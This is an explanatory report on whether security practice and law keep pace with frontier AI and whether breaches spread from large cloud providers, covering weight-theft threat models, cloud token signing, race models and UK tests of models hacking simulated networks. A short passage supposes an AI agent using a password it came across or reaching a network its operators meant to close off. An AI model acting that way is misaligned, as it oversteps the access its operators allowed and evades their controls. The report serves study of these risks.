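# Can security and governance keep pace with advanced AI, and can breaches spread from large cloud providers?

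## Frontier AI labs, the clouds they run on, and the two claims at issue

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They need enormous amounts of computing, much of which comes from hyperscale providers. These are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that rent out computing on a worldwide scale. Banks, hospitals and government departments rent from them too. A lab's security therefore depends on both its own practices and suppliers that serve a large share of the economy.

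Two claims about this arrangement recur in AI policy debates. The pace claim is that security practice and public rules fall behind as AI capability grows. The spread claim is that one breach or failure at a trusted provider can reach thousands of organisations at once. Both sound plausible but are vague without definitions of "keeping pace" and "spreading".

### What a lab has to protect, and from whom

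Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, treats them as the main target for theft because they are the product of everything expensive about training. Reported training costs, which a thief avoids, were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only suitable computers and knowledge of the model's internal structure, which the weights may reveal. The thief can then use it without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. The size of the weights helps the defender a little, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and copying them out requires a large transfer that a lab can watch for.

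*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These sit in code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Unlike model weights, some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call, according to experts at the researchers' workshop. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, but a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

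Training data is a more mixed asset, since labs collect much of it from the public web or buy it from commercial sellers. Customer data belongs to other people. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Those businesses use the models for work such as coding and accounting, so a break-in at the lab could expose their secrets along with the lab's own. Labs also hold unreleased models. A thief who took one would gain abilities that no outsider yet has, possibly before the lab had finished building safeguards for them.

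RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. According to the page for Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, these range from opportunistic criminals after money to well-funded state operations. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. RAND's five security levels match the classes, from SL1, at which a lab can withstand amateurs, to SL5, at which it can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. One tool, a $180 USB cable, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts disagreed about what states can do, but they broadly agreed that insiders, people with legitimate access, are a serious risk. Insiders can also do harm without intending to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues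 count careless talk at conferences and social events as a major danger to algorithmic insights.

RAND's classes all describe human operations. Labs now also have to consider their own models, which they increasingly run as agents that write and execute code, browse the web and use passwords or access keys to finish long tasks. Such an agent is in roughly the same position as an employee. If it acts outside its task, for instance by using a password it came across or reaching a network its operators meant to close off, defences against outside attackers may not stop it.

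### How a cloud keeps its customers apart

Customers of a hyperscale cloud provider can rent processing power and storage (infrastructure), a platform on which to build their own applications, or complete software such as email. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the worldwide market for infrastructure and platform services in 2023, according to *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

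Renting is cheap partly because customers share machines. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a whole computer. Each customer works in a tenant, a separate area inside the shared service. Only software and settings separate one tenant from another. An attacker who compromises the hypervisor could read data or run commands in other customers' virtual machines.

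Tenants also need a way to admit the right people. An identity service does this, and a login to a cloud mailbox shows how:

1. An employee types a password into the identity service's sign-in page and usually adds a second proof, such as a code from a phone.
2. The identity service checks both and writes a token, a short digital statement that names the user, the tenant, the service the user wants and the time at which the token expires.
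3. The identity service signs the token with a signing key, a secret with which a provider marks login tokens as genuine.
4. The employee's browser passes the token to the mail service.
5. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot make them. If the signature and the details are in order, the mailbox opens. The mail service never handles the password.

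A thief's access depends on which of these secrets they steal. A stolen password opens one account, though the second proof may still block the thief. A stolen token typically lets the thief act as one user until it expires or the provider cancels it. A stolen signing key is far worse because the thief can forge tokens for any account at any service that accepts the key, without a password or second proof. In 2023, intruders forged tokens with a stolen Microsoft key.

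### Where a lab depends on others

Frontier AI labs depend most heavily on rented data centres. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 before a sale of shares to the public, shows the scale of this dependence. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Cloud providers own the data centres and chips that run its models, and Kahn puts its commitments to future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, and Anthropic warns that they may "gain insight" into its business. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across several providers and types of chip. It also plans to lease its own data centres, though Forlini says outside partners will manage those too.

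A company that uses one provider's identity service, or login system, for its email often connects other applications to it, so that staff sign in once. Whoever controls the identity service can then get into all of those applications. *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, a 2023 report by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, gives the example of Microsoft's Azure AD, which customers commonly link to Office 365, to business software from Workday and Salesforce, and even to the sign-on system of Amazon's rival cloud.

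AI developers also depend, less visibly, on freely available software packages that outsiders maintain. A package usually runs with the permissions of the program that includes it. RAND lists both accidental flaws in machine-learning software and deliberate tampering with it among the routes to a lab's weights. Hosting firms store and distribute models, datasets and code for many AI developers at once, and may hold the access keys that connect those developers' systems. An attacker who breaks into such a firm can gain the means to enter its customers' accounts.

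Contractors who label data, answer support requests or supply analytics hold some of a lab's information on systems the lab does not run. Outside testers who probe a model for dangerous abilities need a working connection to it, often before release. Tests of hacking skill also need a sealed environment where the model can attack practice targets, and the lab's precautions then depend on how well someone else has sealed that environment.

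### Who controls and who sees what

Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of defence, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the underlying software. The customer decides who may log in, which data to expose and how many backup copies to keep. Mistakes by the customer can lead to large breaches. In 2019 an attacker reached personal data on more than 100 million people that the bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. Investigators later traced the breach to a faulty setting on the bank's side.

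DFRLab calls what the customer gives up "delegated control and visibility". A company with its own data centre can, at least in theory, trace where its data goes and look for weak points, while a cloud customer mostly has to rely on its contract. Some financial institutions told the US Treasury that they did not know how many of a provider's data centres they relied on until there was an incident. After a break-in, the customer may also struggle to get the activity records it needs, because the provider holds them and they may also concern other tenants.

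The provider's view is also incomplete. It may know a large customer's systems well if it helped build them, but Pendleton and colleagues found that for self-service customers it may have little more than billing data and network traffic patterns. Insurers and governments see less than either the provider or the customer. An investigation into a serious incident can therefore begin without anyone having all the relevant information, which affects the quality of the evidence on both claims.

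DFRLab uses the term "compounded dependence" to describe many organisations relying on the same few components inside the cloud. A provider serves every sector with the same identity system and hypervisor, since designing separate ones would make little sense. Some components, including the Linux operating system and Intel processors, also recur across rival providers. This can lead to a common-cause failure, in which many organisations fail together because they share a component. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which researchers disclosed in 2018, lay in widely used processors and threatened the separation between tenants at several providers at once. A customer that splits its work between two clouds may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

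None of this shows that customers would be safer elsewhere. DFRLab accepts that systems on an organisation's own premises are often weaker individually. Their variety limits the damage, however, because an attacker must study each one separately. According to Pendleton and colleagues, insurers see the same trade-off in financial losses. They believe the cloud has made ordinary losses fewer and smaller but the largest possible loss much larger.

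### What "keeping pace" could mean

The pace claim applies the older idea of the pacing problem to AI. This is the idea that law and institutions change more slowly than the technology they are meant to govern. Anthropic has given investors a version of this claim, saying that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies routinely disclose many risks in such documents, and this disclosure does not measure how far safety measures lag behind the models, if they do.

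Governments can also have a reason to act slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, and waiting may leave the public exposed. A late law is therefore not necessarily a failure, and whether it is depends on which of three things "keeping pace" means.

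*Matching speed* compares rates of change. One measure of AI capability is the cyber time horizon, which is the length of security task a model can complete at a set success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. For defence, the relevant measures are how long organisations take to repair flaws and how long legislatures take to pass laws. The deadline for repairs is set by the time to exploit, which runs from when a flaw becomes known to when it is first used in an attack or first confirmed to be usable in one. Comparing rates alone can mislead, because a broad duty to report incidents may remain useful through several generations of models without amendment.

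*Readiness* means that safeguards exist before each new danger does. Labs make promises of this kind in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards, including security, to the capabilities of their models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and note that most risk management remained voluntary. Readiness is fairly easy to test by checking whether the promised safeguard was already working when a model reached the capability named in the framework.

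*Limiting harm afterwards* covers detection, containment and recovery. This is enough for many failures, because a provider can cancel a token, replace a signing key or restore a service. But no one can reliably recall copied weights, so responding quickly after they are copied is a poor substitute for preparing in advance.

### What "spreading" could mean

Failures at a provider can spread to its customers as stolen access, lost service or leaked data. Stolen access means an attacker uses the provider's position to enter customers' systems. Lost service means customers can no longer work. Leaked data means information that customers left with the provider escapes, even though nobody has entered their own systems.

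A breach is unauthorized access to systems or information, while an outage occurs when a system stops working, whether or not anyone attacked it. Both can involve the same type of component, such as an identity service. DFRLab recounts that in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in December 2020, Russian groups abused access to Microsoft's identity service to read confidential email and documents. That same month, an error in allocating storage to Google's identity service made Gmail, YouTube and other products unavailable worldwide for about 45 minutes, without any theft. The categories overlap because an attacker can cause an outage on purpose, as in the 2016 flood of traffic against the internet company Dyn.

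Users notice an outage within minutes, and it ends when service returns, but a breach can stay hidden. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, so public counts of breaches are probably too low. Near misses are flaws that could have caused wide harm but were fixed with no known misuse. They show that an attack was possible, but not that anyone would have attempted it.

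A fair test of the claim that breaches spread must therefore distinguish three groups: organisations that a failure exposed, those that an attacker entered or that lost service, and those that suffered real damage. It must also exclude cases in which many customers made the same mistake. For example, one attacker scanned Amazon's storage service for a common faulty setting and reached the data of more than thirty organisations, including Capital One, without any failure of the separation between tenants. Pendleton and colleagues found in January 2024 that cloud outages had generally not caused long and widespread interruptions. However, criminals and foreign intelligence services had already exploited weaknesses in identity and encryption key management to reach multiple customers of a provider.

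## Theory: why institutions might fall behind and why failures might spread

There are several arguments that security and law will lag behind AI, some of them decades older than the frontier labs. The argument that failures will spread is separate and is based on simple probability.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage and note that later writers cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

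A technology becomes harder to change as other things come to depend on it. For example, the provider of a new cloud identity service can redesign the way it signs login tokens fairly easily. Once thousands of customers have connected their applications, any redesign risks locking out those customers' staff.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be eased. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open and choosing systems that tolerate error. Many small units also leave more room to change course than a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Today's cloud is close to the latter. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act.

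*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives two causes of the pacing problem, in which law and oversight fall behind technology. Many laws assume that technology and knowledge will stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. As an example of the first cause, the US Congress tied a set of air-quality duties to the existing ozone limit, although the same statute required regulators to revisit that limit periodically. Any change to the limit would make the duties absurd.

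Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains the second cause through what American lawyers call ossification. An agency must now complete more analyses and reviews before it can issue a rule than it once did, and its lawyers draft with possible lawsuits in mind. If this is right, the gap could widen even if technology advanced at a steady speed.

The 2011 book supports its claim about technology better than its claim about law. It charts exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge, but for the law it relies heavily on examples and on experts' opinions that regulation is struggling. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) had already objected to comparing law and technology as if they were in a race. It argues that the image treats both as being at a measurable stage of progress, and that the people who use it do not explain why that makes sense.

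### Whether the law has to catch up

Much new technology needs no new law. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses points out that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Someone who bribes an engineer to copy model weights likewise commits offences under existing law.

Bennett Moses distinguishes four kinds of problem that can arise. A new activity may need rules of its own. It may be unclear how existing rules apply to the activity. Those rules may cover too much or too little. The original reason for a rule may have disappeared. An AI agent that logs in with a password it came across raises the problem of unclear rules, because legislators wrote laws against unauthorised access with human intruders in mind. A legislature can be late in solving one of these problems and have no need to act on the others.

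Technology-neutral drafting is meant to keep laws useful for longer. Bennett Moses gives the example of a rule requiring every car to have anti-lock brakes. A neutral version would require every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. That would be fair to all existing types of brakes, but it would still exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A more general goal could avoid this problem, but a duty to "preserve human life" would give a car maker almost no guidance. Bennett Moses concludes that legislatures should set fairly general goals and let expert agencies write and update the details. Dickinson cautions that Congress tried to write a technology-neutral copyright statute in 1976, but home video recorders and streaming still led to disputes it had not foreseen.

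Legislators can also tie a rule to a model's capabilities instead of to a date. For example, a law could require stronger protection for the weights of any model that can carry out a defined kind of cyberattack unaided. Legislators would not have to amend the law for each new model, but someone would have to test each model early enough, and skilfully enough to bring out what it can do. The delay would then come from testing instead of legislation, and would probably be shorter but harder for outsiders to see.

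Dickinson mainly objects that early rules often address the wrong problem. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, when computers were unfamiliar and mostly belonged to large institutions. A 1996 amendment extended it to essentially any machine connected to the internet. Under the law's wording, employees who checked personal email at work against company policy could then be offenders, and companies began to use the law in ordinary business disputes. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021, in a 6–3 decision. This history also gives some support to broad drafting, because the same wording covers break-ins at cloud services that did not exist in 1996.

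Both sides of this debate accept that lawmaking is slow but disagree about the remedy. Marchant and colleagues' book proposes expiry dates, compulsory reviews, faster rule-making and regulation by broad principles, though it concedes that principles create uncertainty and can harden into rules. Dickinson would legislate less and let courts extend general law case by case, partly because large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) says the gap between technology and law "forces governments to rethink their approach".

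A lag matters only if it allows harm that general law, contracts or engineering would not have prevented or put right. Late rules may do little harm in the case of outages, because courts can order a provider to compensate its customers. Dickinson's case for waiting is much weaker for harms that courts cannot undo, such as the copying of model weights. The introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book gives two more reasons not to wait until a technology is nearly in use: officials who follow it from the start understand it better, and its design may be too entrenched to change by then.

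Security practice differs from law in that the people who must keep up can use the new technology themselves. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's maker, who can search the code before releasing it. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the maker has to find and repair every dangerous one, and customers then have to install the repairs. AI speeds up the search for both sides, but it does less to speed up installation at, for example, a hospital that cannot restart its systems during the day. A cloud provider has an advantage because it can repair its own service once for every tenant. Theory alone cannot establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

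### Who bears the cost of a breach

Externalities could keep security weak even if nobody were slow to respond. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $20 million and its customers $180 million. A safeguard priced at $2 million a year would cut that chance to 2%, saving $6 million a year on average. But only $600,000 of that saving goes to the provider, so a provider that counts only its own losses will not buy the safeguard.

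*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) formalizes this argument for frontier labs. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, so a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the added danger. With three similar labs, that share is a third. Gan models a loss of control over AI, and the result does not fully apply to break-ins, because a lab whose weights are stolen loses part of its own lead and its rivals do not share that loss. A self-interested lab should therefore protect its weights better than its customers' data, and do least to prevent a thief from using the model to harm strangers.

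Liability, contracts and reputation can all shift the cost back to the company. If the provider in the example had to compensate its customers in full, it would buy the safeguard. Customers could also pay extra for better security, but only if they could recognise it, and cloud customers see little of what happens inside a provider. Scale helps somewhat, because a provider buys the safeguard once, while a hundred firms that run their own systems would each have to buy it. The provider's modest private gain may therefore still cover the price.

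### What a race adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can lead careful teams to take risks. In its model, *n* teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

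If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is short:

1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*.
2. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s × e*, so the cut gains the team *εse/µ*.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by *ε*. The cost is *ε/n*.
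4. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at *s = µ/(en)*. If that figure is 1 or more, they choose full safety.

When *µ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risk. A race therefore does not always end in recklessness. The result depends on how much the teams mind losing and how much they gain by cutting corners.

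Gan estimates how strong this pressure might be among labs. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership rather than from the externality. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not measurements of real labs. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing into research, then sets the strength of the contest to the value that produces that choice.

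Economists disagree about whether a greater danger would slow competitors racing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not. A catastrophe would strike every competitor regardless of who caused it, so the loss cancels out when each one weighs its options. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different result in a model of two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last. At high risk, racing is no longer stable because the leader gains by pausing until safety work catches up.

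Whether firms hold back depends partly on what they can see of each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that at high risk firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring turns the situation into a war of attrition. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another afterwards. Frontier labs release one system after another and can respond to their rivals, so the newer models seem closer to their situation. This creates a problem for security, because a lab that hides its unreleased systems from spies also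 hides them from rivals whose restraint depends on seeing them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers limited evidence on how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

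They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. This held in every version of the analysis. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that players who were ahead tended to play more safely. That result was only just statistically significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in the other. The participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment does not test the externality argument.

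None of these models includes theft, which weakens the race argument as applied to security. A lab whose weights are stolen may lose its lead to a competitor, so even a company that cares only about winning has a reason to invest in some security. The pressure to cut security is likely to fall mainly on measures that slow researchers' daily work, such as isolated networks and tight access limits, especially where outsiders get most of the benefit.

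### How one failure becomes a hundred

The claim that failures spread depends mainly on whether organisations fail separately or together. If each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, an average of one will fail each year, whether or not their risks are connected.

If each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they run separate systems that fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. This is the sum of 100!/(*k*!(100 − *k*)!) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*) for every *k* from 10 to 100. If they all depend on one provider with the same 1% risk, and fail only when it fails, then on average all hundred fail together in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other 99. This is called a common-cause failure. The average number of failures does not reveal it, because that average is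 one a year in both cases.

The comparison is unfair to the provider, which can afford specialists that a small firm cannot. Suppose the provider is five times more reliable than its customers would be alone, with a yearly failure risk of 0.2%. The expected number of firms that fail drops from one a year to one every five years. But the chance that all hundred fail together in a given year is one in 500, about 26,000 times the chance that ten or more independent firms would fail in the same year. To bring the risk of ten or more failures down to the independent level, the provider would have to be about 130,000 times more reliable than its customers.

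| Arrangement of the hundred firms | Average failures a year | Yearly chance that ten or more fail | Yearly chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, 1% risk each | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One provider, 1% risk | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One provider, 0.2% risk | 0.2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Five independent providers, 0.2% risk each, twenty firms per provider | 0.2 | About 1 in 100 | Practically zero |

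Dividing the firms among five providers keeps the average number of failures low and almost rules out all the firms failing at once, but a failure that hits twenty firms together becomes five times as likely as the collapse of the single provider. The division protects against total failure only if the five providers fail independently, and rival clouds share some components.

Whether concentration is worth it also depends on how much worse a failure is when many firms fail together. With the 0.2% provider, each firm fails a fifth as often as it would alone, so sharing the provider does more harm on average only if a failure harms a firm more than five times as much when all hundred fail together. For many businesses it probably would not, and some customers might even be more forgiving when everyone is offline. A hospital could be harmed much more, because the neighbouring hospitals that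 would normally take its patients would be offline too. Repair crews and insurers would also have to deal with every victim at once.

The sum leaves out several practical factors. Many failures reach only some of a provider's customers, and customers still make mistakes that no provider can prevent. Attackers also choose their targets. A provider with a hundred customers is a more valuable target than any one of them, so its risk of attack may rise as it grows, unlike the risk of a random hardware fault. But a large provider can also detect an attack on one customer and protect the rest within hours. A provider that divides its service into isolated sections, each with its own signing keys, could keep much of the benefit of scale while limiting how far a failure spreads.

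### What would count against these arguments

Laws nearly always arrive after inventions, so a useful theory of lag has to predict more than that. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, proposes measuring how long reports of a problem take to arrive, how long institutions take to respond, and how much of the field existing reporting covers. If security and governance are falling behind AI, attackers should increasingly exploit flaws before organisations repair them, and models should reach dangerous abilities before the promised safeguards are working. Evidence against this would include repair times that fall as fast as the time to exploit, or older general laws that handle new incidents without amendment.

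If the externality argument is right, companies should protect their own assets better than their customers' data, and their security should improve when liability or large customers make them pay for failures. A provider that quickly fixed flaws that harmed only others, without such pressure, would be hard to reconcile with this argument. The race argument predicts that labs postpone inconvenient security work when a rival catches up. A lab that repeatedly held back a competitive model until its defences were ready would be evidence against it, particularly if nobody had forced the delay.

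For the claim that breaches can spread from large cloud providers, the distribution of losses matters more than the average. Independent failures should produce a steady stream of small incidents, while dependence on shared providers should produce long quiet periods and an occasional event with very many victims. The claim would be much weaker if failures at large providers usually affected only a few customers.

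## Measurements: how fast AI attack skill, patching and lawmaking move

Researchers measure AI models' hacking skill in controlled tests. For attacks and repairs, they rely on much less tidy records that companies and governments keep for other purposes.

### How the UK measures hacking skill

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how it estimates a model's cyber time horizon:

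1. AISI collects self-contained security tasks and gives each one a length, which is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others.
2. The model attempts the tasks without help. It may use at most 2.5 million text tokens per task. These are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes, and have nothing to do with login tokens.
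3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes.
4. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. The doubling time is the number of months the curve takes to double.

In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

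Many people quote a shorter doubling time of about four months. IoT Insider reported that British officials said capability doubles roughly every four months. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at frontier labs, cites a UK assessment of "at least every four months (versus eight previously)". Four months is a reasonable reading of the evidence after Mythos Preview, but it is a little shorter than the 4.7 months AISI estimated from earlier models.

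Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results since late 2024 of METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models on software engineering tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a separate study of hacking tasks, which found doubling times of 5.7 months for models released since 2024 and 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019.

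The main weakness of AISI's measure is that its tasks have become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the limit on text tokens, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

The token limit has a large effect on the result. In the separate study, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed, and the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A time horizon in hours therefore means little without the token limit and success rate used to measure it. The doubling time is more robust because every model gets the same limit, but it may still understate the pace of progress, since newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones.

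### From single tasks to whole networks

A real intrusion takes many steps, so AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Models also improved quickly on single tasks. None could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73%.

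AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, but their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

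| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

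Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The speed of progress surprised even AISI, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

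The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had acknowledged similar gaps in its earlier ranges, which lacked active defenders and defensive software and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. In an unwatched range, a model can try something else after a careless action that, in a real company, could alert an analyst and end the attack. AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

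Ranges also leave out things that help attackers. Real networks have staff who can be talked into mistakes and machines that have been forgotten. A criminal can try a thousand companies and succeed if only a few are careless, while AISI's result concerns one fixed target.

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the public would not get the same help from the released versions. Someone who stole the weights could get that help, so the results are a fair guide to what an attacker could gain from a poorly secured lab.

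Evaluators outside government also found a large improvement, but with clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top tier.

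noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a consultancy's blog post, draws attention to a gap in OpenAI's own figures. The model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may simply be harder, or the model may have met the older ones in its training data. Either way, a perfect score on an old public test says little about how a model would handle unfamiliar software.

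### Whether progress is on trend

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that the newest models' cyber skills follow a longstanding trend rather than a break from the past. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that represents six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. The testimony also lists flaws that AI systems found on their own. In 2024, a system in a US government contest found and repaired such a flaw in the database program SQLite. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws, and a Google agent found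 about 20.

This evidence is indirect. SWE-bench tests programming, and its scores are capped at 100%, so a large jump in skill would look small near the top. The lists of flaws come from teams with different methods and budgets. AISI's time horizons measure hacking directly, and by that measure Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above trend. The testimony also predates the Zero Energy results by six months.

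The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both describe rapid growth that had been visible for some time. The forum's member companies have an interest in presenting their progress as orderly. But if Meserole is right, governments had warning and the new models still surprised many officials. That would support the claim about pace, since institutions can fall behind even a predictable rise if they don't track it.

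### What defenders have gained

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic held the model back from general release. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for defenders it has vetted.

Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. According to a wiki page titled *Zero Day Clock*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, of which only three warranted an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Statistics that rely on CVE entries, including the best-known record of how fast attackers move, therefore miss most of this defensive work.

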